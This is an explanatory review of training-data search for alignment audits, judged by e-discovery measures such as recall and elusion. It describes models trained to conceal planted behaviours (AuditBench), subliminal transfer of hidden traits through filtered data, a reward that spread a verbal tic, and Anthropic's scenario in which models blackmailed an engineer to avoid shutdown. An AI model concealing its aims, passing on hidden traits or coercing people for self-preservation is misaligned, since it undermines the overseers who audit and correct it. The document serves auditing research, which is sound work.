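# Searching training data for the origins of unwanted model behaviour, measured by e-discovery standards

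## Training data search, alignment audits and e-discovery

A training data search is a search of the text a language model learned from, done to find the documents behind something the model does. The behaviour is usually one the developer did not intend, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has unwanted aims or habits, and why, and searching the training data can be part of it. Lawyers have long done similar work in e-discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side searches its own electronic files for documents the other side has requested. Courts, litigants and researchers have developed tests of how well such a search was done, but only some of them carry over well to training data.

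### What a model learns from

Developers train a language model in stages, with different data at each stage. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data along with the models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes below. The last three rows are for the "Think" version, which reasons in writing before it answers.

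| Stage | What one item looks like | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | a web page, an academic paper, a file of code | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents |
| Mid-training | a maths problem with its solution, a quiz question, a selected web page | 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | a prompt with an answer to imitate | about 2.27 million examples |
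| Preference training (DPO) | a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | a prompt with a way of scoring answers | 104,869 prompts |

In pretraining, the model goes through a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and predicts the next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more likely. About 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens come from ordinary web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. The institute started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering them for spam, length and language and then removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The training mix was sampled from these and the other sources. The sampling favoured pages that a quality classifier had scored highly, and included the best of them up to seven times. An auditor therefore needs to search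 the final mix rather than the raw web crawl, and to account for the repeated documents.

Mid-training repeats the same training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data. More than half of Olmo 3's mid-training data is synthetic, mostly written by other language models. A short further stage gets the model used to long documents.

The remaining stages make up post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3, the preferred answers came from a fairly strong model and the rejected ones from a very weak one. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the preferred answers by topic and for signs that another company's model had written them, but left the rejected answers unfiltered.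 The model learns from the difference between the two, so an auditor has to read them side by side. A habit might come from something that the preferred answers tend to have and the rejected ones lack, even if no single answer looks odd.

Reinforcement learning poses another problem for searchers because the model learns from answers it writes during training, which the published prompts do not contain. A program or a second model scores these answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. An auditor would want the log of answers and scores or, failing that, the scoring rules.

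Other current open models have larger pretraining sets. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 20 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion for a smaller model in the same family. Post-training datasets are much smaller. Assuming four bytes a token, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining data at 23.7 terabytes and the whole family's post-training data at 180 gigabytes. The amount of post-training data also changes between releases. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that the previous generation, OLMo 2, had 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 reinforcement learning samples.

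The training stages overlap more than the table shows. NVIDIA mixed SFT-style data into pretraining, including multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, with reasoning written by another company's model. Someone looking for the source of a model's moral verdicts could easily assume that such material was used only in post-training, and search the wrong files.

### Why an auditor would look at the data

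Most auditing methods work on the finished model. The auditor chats with it, gives it the openings of sentences to complete, or inspects its internal activity. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods work. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to it. A language model acting as the investigator examined each one and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

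The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results depended heavily on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger one would probably do better, but ten guesses is a generous allowance. None of the 13 tool configurations searched the training data, so the experiment shows the limits of questioning a model but not whether a data search would have done better.

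Searching the training data may sometimes reveal a behaviour that test prompts miss because it appears only in unusual circumstances. The documents that taught the behaviour are in the data whether or not anyone triggers it. In half of the *AuditBench* models, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour with 3,000 demonstration conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, so anyone who could open that file would see the behaviour in half the conversations. Real training sets are much larger, which makes such examples harder to find. The same 3,000 conversations would be about one in 750 of Olmo 3's SFT examples and fewer than one in a million of its pretraining documents.

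Training data can also help an auditor work out why a model behaves as it does. Testing can establish that a model flatters people, but the remedy depends on whether the flattery came from web text, from SFT answers that a flattering model wrote, or from preference pairs that consistently favoured the warmer answer. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, hold that investigating a model's behaviour requires information about pretraining, and that an account of the later stages cannot replace it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) asserts in its title that discussion of AI in the pretraining data causes self-fulfilling alignment or misalignment. If that is right, an auditor who looks only at post-training data will miss some of the causes.

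Many developers publish a model's weights, which lets outsiders run and test the model, but keep its training data private. Islam and Zaman examined the documentation of 27 such releases, and only one met their criterion for naming the public data sets used.

### How e-discovery works

In American civil lawsuits, a party can demand documents from its opponent. As Oard and Webber (2013) describe in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, the requesting party writes a request, for instance for everything concerning the design of a certain valve. The producing party searches its own files and hands over the responsive documents (those that fall under the request), except privileged ones such as letters to its lawyers. Both sides usually make requests, so each takes both roles.

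Under this arrangement, the requesting party has to write its request without seeing the files, and the party that can see them may be the one they would harm. The rules are meant to reduce this problem by requiring the two sides to meet before trial and agree on a plan. A court can also penalise a producing party for handing over too little, or for hiding the responsive documents among many others.

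Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 allows discovery of unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Within those limits, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, read the rules as requiring a reasonable search, not a perfect one, since no review by people or machines finds every responsive document. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software and whose customers benefit from a forgiving standard. But Oard and Webber, who wrote from a university, describe the law the same way. Disputes are about what counts as reasonable. Typically the requesting party complains that the production is incomplete, and the producing party replies that its process was sound and that it knows its own files best.

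Reading every document has long been impractical in e-discovery. Reviewers in research exercises between 2006 and 2008 averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour, and Oard and Webber cite one review of 1.6 million documents that took 225 lawyers nearly 2,000 hours each. Litigants turned to keyword search to reduce the number of documents to review, and later to technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a classifier trained on human decisions ranks or sorts the remaining documents. At 20 documents an hour, one person would need about 113,000 hours to read Olmo 3's SFT examples and more than 190 million hours to read its pretraining documents.

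### Four measures of a search

When software decides which documents a person will see, someone has to ask what it left out. Lawyers took their measures for this from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, 50 of which are relevant. A search returns 80 documents and discards the rest.

| | Sought | Not sought | Total |
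|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Discarded | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of all the documents sought that the search found: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of the documents returned that are of the kind sought: 40 of 80, or 50%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of the whole collection that is of the kind sought: 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Lawyers also call it richness.
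- **Elusion** is the share of the discarded documents that are of the kind sought: 10 of 920, or about 1.1%.

E-discovery puts recall first because low recall does more damage than low precision, which wastes the reader's time. A web search engine, by contrast, mainly needs a few good results at the top. An auditor also needs high recall, because if a search finds only a third of the documents behind an unwanted behaviour and the developer removes them, the remaining documents may well still produce it.

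Elusion is the easiest of the four measures to misread. The search in the table had an elusion of 1.1% but found only 80% of the relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues describe it as a common error to conclude from such a figure that a search found nearly 99% of them. Recall can be far lower at the same elusion. If another collection of 1,000 documents contains only 10 relevant ones, and a search returns 80 documents but misses all 10, the 920 discarded documents include those 10. Elusion is again 1.1%, but recall is zero. Elusion therefore means little unless the prevalence is also known.

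Precision is also the only one of the four measures that a searcher can calculate from the returned documents alone. The other three depend on documents nobody has read, so the searcher has to estimate them by sampling.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

E-discovery and training data search both involve huge collections, but training datasets are larger. Ahmadia and colleagues cite an antitrust case in which the defendants gathered the equivalent of eighty million pages. Olmo 3 has nearly fifty times as many pretraining documents as that case had pages.

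In both e-discovery and training data search, few of the documents are relevant. Ahmadia and colleagues give 2% as their example of a low prevalence of responsive documents. If the 3,000 planted conversations were added to Olmo 3's pretraining data, they would make up less than 0.0001% of the documents.

In both e-discovery and training data search, the searcher has a stake in the result. A company defending a lawsuit would rather not find a damaging memo. A developer auditing its own model has more mixed motives. It presumably wants to fix the fault, but tracing it to a few stray web pages is cheaper and less embarrassing than tracing it to the developer's own method of choosing preferred answers. An outsider without the data has to take the developer's word for how well it searched, just as a requesting party has to take the company's.

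The main difference is that a lawyer looks for documents about a subject, while an auditor looks for documents that caused a behaviour. These are origin documents, in the sense that training without them and others like them would weaken the behaviour. Before training the larger Olmo 3 Think model, for example, Ettinger and colleagues removed SFT answers in which the assistant gave itself an identity other than Olmo. A model trained without that precaution might introduce itself under another company's name. A lawyer's request would cover every document that mentions the company, possibly millions, and a competent reader could rule on each by reading it. Most would be news stories and product pages with no bearing on how the assistant introduces itself, while some of the documents responsible might never name the company. Reading the documents cannot show which ones caused the behaviour,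 but the auditor, unlike the lawyer, can remove the suspected ones, train the model again and see whether it still gets its own name wrong.

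## What makes a document the origin of a behaviour

Estimating a search's recall requires first deciding which documents it should find. In a lawsuit, the other side's request largely determines this. An auditor of training data has no such request, and "the documents behind the behaviour" can mean at least three things.

### Showing, causing alone and causing together

Suppose a chat model ends far too many of its answers with "Stay curious!" The auditor could look for:

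- documents that show the behaviour, which here means any training text containing the sign-off
- documents whose removal alone would weaken the behaviour
- groups of documents whose joint removal would weaken it

Suppose a model has learned to end its answers with "Stay curious!" from 500 SFT answers that end that way because one helper model wrote them all. If the developer deletes one of them and retrains, the model will almost certainly behave as before, because 499 remain. Deleting all 500 would probably remove the habit. A newspaper column mocking chatbots that say "Stay curious!" also contains the phrase, but deleting every such column might change nothing. Other SFT answers could help cause the behaviour without containing the phrase, if they close with a different cheerful line and push the model towards sign-offs in general.

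Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports what a model said, and contributive attribution finds a training source that influenced the model to say it. They warn that contributive attribution can turn up texts whose content is unrelated to the answer.

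In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the passages that state a fact are also the ones that most influence a model's answer. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and took about 5,400 facts, such as which country a college is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and ten with TrackStar, their own influence method. BM25's ten included a passage stating the fact in 84.5% of cases, against 51.5% for TrackStar. They then gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. One influential passage said that a man was born in Amsterdam, which doesn't state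 his native language but makes Dutch a good guess.

An extra step at the end of training doesn't show what removing a passage would have done, though. The model may have little left to learn from a passage it has already absorbed, even if that passage mattered the first time. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often for larger models, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

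Testing documents by removing one at a time is unreliable when the training data contains redundant copies. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) gives an exact result for a simplified case in which a model handles a kind of input correctly as long as at least one training example of that kind remains. If there are two or more such examples, removing any one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value (the effect of removing it alone) of zero.

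The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit among the examples instead. It credits each example with the average improvement it brings when the examples are added in random order. If *m* examples are interchangeable and one is enough to learn from, only the first one added brings any improvement, and each example comes first in 1/*m* of the orders. If the improvement is *ρ*, each example gets *ρ*/*m*. Each of the 500 sign-off answers would therefore get 1/500 of the effect, which is more sensible than zero. But calculating exact Shapley values for a real model would mean retraining it on an enormous number of subsets, and a real habit presumably takes more than one example to learn.

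The problem can arise without exact copies. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes clusters of training points that would change the model if removed together, though removing any one of them would barely change it. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that even a training example identical to the test case may have little effect, because a different example nearer the boundary between two categories can do more to determine where that boundary lies.

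*Datamodels* (2022) estimated how large such groups have to be for 300 test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. It defines the "data support" of a prediction as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes the model get it wrong on average. About a fifth of the pictures had an estimated support of fewer than 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set. These results are for image classifiers, so the percentage can't be applied directly to language models. A prediction may also have more than one such set, in which case there is no reason to call one of them the origin rather than another.

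For *Under the Influence* (2026), researchers trained small language models and chose to study grammatical patterns that plausibly depend on specific training examples. Even for these patterns, interactions across examples played a considerable role.

An auditor therefore needs to consider joint removal, which is why the definition of an origin document refers to training without it "and others like it". Someone has to decide in what respect the documents are alike before removing them, and a wrong guess leaves part of the group in the training data. Three investigations show how hard it can be to guess correctly.

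### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an odd verbal habit through its training process. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

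Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A habit picked up from the internet at large should have been spread more evenly.

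OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task without them. One reward signal, built to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it explained the goblins there but not elsewhere. Staff then tracked the words during training, with and without the instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A reward meant for one personality had apparently taught the model to mention goblins more often in general.

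Staff only then searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, and they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI explains these examples by a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of those answers mention creatures, the model mentions creatures more often, and its answers become SFT data that strengthens the habit.

The search went fairly well. The two words were easy to look for, but a search for goblins would have missed the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that further investigation found. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so adding every creature to the search terms would have lowered precision.

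The SFT examples plausibly count as origin documents for GPT-5.5, because training without them should weaken the habit. They are also products of the habit, since earlier models wrote them. A developer who deleted them all but kept the reward would probably see the goblins return during the next round of reinforcement learning. A search of the SFT data with perfect recall would have found every example but not the scoring rule that first caused the habit.

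The evidence for the loop is mostly correlational. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but does not report a model with only one of these changes. GPT-5.5 comes closest to a natural experiment. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Reused SFT data would explain the increase, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the reward may also have contributed.

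### Traits that no document shows

The goblin examples at least contained the word "goblin". In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from data that a teacher model wrote, even though the data has no apparent connection to the trait.

The usual experiment starts with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The experimenter instructs the teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats, and keeps that instruction in place while asking it to continue short sequences of numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The student then trains on the prompts and the remaining answers, without the instruction. Finally, the experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal.

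In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher model. They trained one student through a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can take. At rank 1, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student whose weights were all free to change named it 3% of the time.

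Under the joint-removal test, the sequences are clearly origin documents for the first student but barely qualify for the second. Even with the text and the starting model, an auditor can't tell whether the sequences are origin documents without knowing the training method.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning was a by-product of low-rank adapters, of which LoRA is the usual kind. They found the effect strongest at middle ranks and absent when all the weights can change. Feng and colleagues retuned the learning rate for each rank and found instead that the effect falls steadily as rank rises. Penalties that hold the model close to its starting point strengthened the effect, and so did more unique data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect does not need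 an adapter, by producing it in a small model while training every weight.

Nief and colleagues also trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standing instruction that the student was ChatGPT. A rank-8 student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction named Qwen instead. An auditor who tested only under the Qwen instruction would see no behaviour to explain and have no reason to suspect the data.

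#### Does the student need the teacher's base model?

The experiments usually start the teacher and student from the same base model, and several results suggest that transfer requires this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers named cats, dogs and tigers no more often than an untrained one. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same limit for a skill. Training a model on answers to unrelated requests from a model that was better at counting letters raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, but the skill did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

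Tang and colleagues searched more thoroughly for exceptions and found some. They varied the random starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, the pretraining corpus, the model size and the architecture, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers generated by an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control did, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different data order, 19% exceeded every control, and the median gain fell to 0.8 points, though the largest was 61. When the teacher and student had different architectures, Pythia and OLMo, 14% exceeded every control and the median gain was 2.5 points.

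So sharing a base model makes a very large difference, although it isn't strictly necessary, at least in these small models. Synthetic data from a model closely related to the one under audit therefore deserves more suspicion than the same amount from an unrelated model, and a record of which model wrote each document may be more useful to an auditor than the text.

#### Where the trait sits

If no single sequence shows the trait, it may still be present in the collection as a whole. Tang and colleagues built new sequences by drawing each number at random, matching the biased teacher's number frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbours. Training on these sequences still produced 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Frequency is a property of the whole collection, so a reviewer who reads documents one at a time cannot see it.

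Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the trait by searching for the standing instruction that would make the whole dataset most probable. Their method first learns a string of numerical vectors that has this effect, then asks the model to put the vectors into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. With 10,000 number sequences per dataset, it identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven other ways of searching for an instruction never did. It also recovered traits from datasets that had left the student's behaviour unchanged, so a good enough method can evidently detect a trait in a dataset that does not pass it on.

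Nor does a teacher have to write anything. In logit-linear selection, the experimenter starts from an existing preference dataset and scores each pair of answers by

*w* = [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

Here π is the probability a model gives to an answer, *p* is the user's prompt, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and *s* is a hidden instruction, such as one to love cats. The score is high when the instruction shifts the model further towards the preferred answer. Training on only the highest-scoring pairs can pass on the trait. Every pair was already in the dataset, so the selection of pairs carries the trait. Something similar could conceivably happen by accident whenever a model with its own leaning filters preference data.

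Some sequences may still matter more than others. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ranked number sequences with an influence method. When the trait was a love of dogs, the top 30% of sequences reproduced the whole effect in one Qwen model. The ranking worked less well for a love of elephants, and filtering whole sequences mostly failed on OLMo 3.

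Whether a document shows a trait also depends on who reads it. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests in prose, and a filter removes every answer in which it or an LLM judge detects the trait. The trait still passes to the student model, sometimes even when the student has a different base model. One explanation, consistent with results from Feng and colleagues, is that the prose keeps faint traces of the trait that people and LLM judges can often detect after all.

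Filtering out bad conduct can also fail. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on synthetic records of an AI agent at work, and it became more inclined to leak information in test scenarios. Removing the harmful actions from the records before training did not meaningfully lower the rate of leaking. The behaviour evidently came at least partly from documents that did not show it. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every model, so the study provides little evidence about blackmail.

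### Anthropic and the blackmail scenario

A better-known claim about origins concerns blackmail. In a simulated company, an AI agent reads emails revealing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers, puts the rate at up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and at zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said on X that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

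*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports no search of the pretraining data. Its evidence comes from interventions, and it says only that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

One intervention changed only the test, giving the AI a name other than Claude in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research. With that change, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model had stopped acting as the character its safety training gave it and reverted to older expectations of how an AI in a story acts.

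Other interventions added training data, such as fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them centred on blackmail. These stories reduced misbehaviour in the test scenarios. A larger set, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic also tested the rival explanation, that post-training had been rewarding the behaviour, by running a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the rewards had been encouraging blackmail. But the run focused on alignment data, so it is weak evidence about the rest of post-training, such as the rewards for coding and other skills.

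New training can override a behaviour regardless of where it came from. The drop in blackmail to 19% after training on good stories therefore shows that such stories can reduce blackmail, but not whether bad stories caused it. To test that, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without the evil-AI text, and Kutasov and colleagues report no such run.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports something close to the missing test. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with and without text about AI. To remove that text, they used a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced what it flagged with other text. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, in thousands of scenarios. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.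 On a second set, the figures were 40% and 22%.

This is joint removal, and it worked, so the AI text as a group seems to contain origin documents. But the result does not confirm Anthropic's claim. The blocklist removed discussion of AI in general, not just sinister AI. The test was multiple choice, and a model picking at random would score 50%, so 45% may reflect random choice more than a preference for misaligned answers. Adding extra documents about misaligned AIs, about 1% of the data, raised the main figure only to 51% and left the second at 40%.

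Adding the same amount of text about well-behaved AIs cut the main figure to 9%, a much bigger change than filtering achieved. That fits the other half of Anthropic's explanation, which is that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data consisted of chats in which the model used no tools, so it had hardly any examples of how to behave as an agent. If this gap was part of the cause, searching the training data can't find the whole origin, because part of it is the lack of such examples.

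### Two kinds of recall

An auditor should therefore report recall of the documents that show the behaviour separately from recall of the documents that caused it. The auditor can estimate the first by reading a random sample, as lawyers do, but not the second.

Suppose that 200 documents show a behaviour, 100 helped to cause it, and 40 did both. A search that returns exactly the 200 has a recall of 100% for documents that show the behaviour and 40% for documents that helped to cause it. Reporting the 100% as the recall for causes would be a serious mistake, and an easy one to make, because that figure takes much less work to get.

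Even the second figure does not measure how much of the behaviour would disappear if the documents found were removed. If ten near-identical documents taught a habit and any one of them is enough to teach it, a search that finds nine has a recall of 90%, but a model trained without those nine will still learn the habit from the tenth. In the cat experiment, the first figure is undefined because none of the 25,800 number sequences shows a love of cats, so the denominator is zero.

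## Keyword search, semantic search and reading by language models

Keyword search, semantic search and LLM judges all select documents by their content. They can find documents that show a behaviour, which are usually the sensible place to start looking for its cause, but they don't test whether a document affected the model.

### Exact phrases

The simplest keyword search looks for a phrase exactly as typed. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so the search engine sorts the text beforehand. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All the occurrences of "stay curious" are therefore next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. The engine compares the phrase with the text at the middle of the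 list to find which half to search, then repeats this with that half. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it takes about 41 steps to find the first occurrence in the list and as many again to find the last. The engine calculates the number of occurrences from those two positions.

On a corpus of that size, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Building the index took about two days on one large machine and used 10 terabytes of disk. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text, which made searches slower, and indexed 46 terabytes of web text. That is about twice the estimated size of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining data, so an auditor who has the data can search all of it for a phrase.

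Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used the same kind of index with the model's own answer as the query. Their system searches the full training data of OLMo 2, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer such stretch.
2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and rarest, judging by how common their individual tokens are. From an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
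3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and answer.

The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds. The second and third suit a casual reader better than an auditor. For example, "Stay curious!" is short and its words are fairly common, so the system would probably drop it. If the system kept it, the auditor would see at most ten of the 500 SFT answers from which the model learned it. The fourth step can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that this step can merge two overlapping stretches of text into a passage that never occurs whole in the training data.

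Small changes of wording break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a method that compares overlapping fragments, because the new names split each passage into short pieces that also appeared in many other documents.

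Liu and colleagues warn against reading OLMoTrace's matches as causes. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an OLMo 2 model and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, an auditor trying to explain a verdict would mostly have learned where the model's phrasing came from.

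### Ranking by keywords with BM25

An exact-phrase search sorts documents into those that contain the phrase and those that do not. BM25, the keyword formula that Chang and colleagues compared with an influence method, instead gives each document a score. The version in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) is

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*ₐᵥ))

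IDF(*t*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

The sum runs over each word *t* in the query *q*. The word occurs *f* times in document *d*, which has length *L*, and the average document length is *L*ₐᵥ. The collection has *N* documents, and *n* of them contain the word. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight.

The searcher chooses the other two numbers, *k*₁ and *b*. Each repetition of a word raises the score by less than the one before, and *k*₁ controls how quickly these gains shrink. *b* controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents, which contain more words of every kind. The textbook chapter *Okapi BM25* suggests a *k*₁ between 1.2 and 2 and a *b* of 0.75.

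Suppose an auditor searches for "stay curious" in 1,000 documents that average 100 words each. "Stay" occurs in 200 of them and "curious" in 10, so their IDFs are 1.608 and 4.557, which sum to 6.165. One document is a chatbot answer that ends "Stay curious!", and another is a newspaper column that mocks chatbots for ending answers this way. With *k*₁ at 1.2 and *b* at 0.75, the two documents score as follows.

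| | Chatbot answer | Newspaper column |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 100 | 200 |
| Occurrences of each word | 1 | 3 |
| Multiplier for repetition and length | 1 / (1 + 1.2) = 0.4545 | 3 / (3 + 2.1) = 0.5882 |
| Score | 6.165 × 0.4545 = 2.80 | 6.165 × 0.5882 = 3.63 |

BM25 ranks the column first, although the chatbot answer is much more likely to have taught the model its sign-off. An answer that ends "Keep exploring!" would score zero if it contained neither "stay" nor "curious". BM25 also ignores word order, so a document about curious tourists who stay in hostels could score well.

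Scoring every document that contains at least one query word becomes slow at a billion documents. *Hierarchical BM25* (2026) divides the corpus into clusters and scores only the documents in the clusters it searches, which hold about 4% of the corpus. It cannot find a document in any other cluster, whatever words that document contains.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the best-known measurement of what keyword search misses. Blair and Maron tested IBM's STAIRS system on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which lawyers were to use in defending a large corporate lawsuit. STAIRS could search the full text for any combination of words, such as two words in the same sentence.

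The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers graded each retrieved document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard.

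Blair and Maron then estimated the recall of 40 of the searches and used the other 11 to check their method. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be impractically large. They instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing that the searches had not retrieved these documents. The estimates left out relevant documents elsewhere in the unretrieved material, so they are upper limits on recall. In *STAIRS redux*, Blair (1996) suggested that the same method might allow fair comparisons of recall between systems.

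Average recall was 20%, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%, and average precision was 79%. When a lawyer ran the searches for five of the requests, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could be due to chance.

The lawyers' confidence is easy to understand, because they saw only the documents that the searches returned, and about four in five of those were relevant.

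#### Why the searches missed so much

The searches failed mainly because the people who wrote the documents used words the searchers did not think of. In one request, about an accident, critics called the event an "accident", but people who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents.

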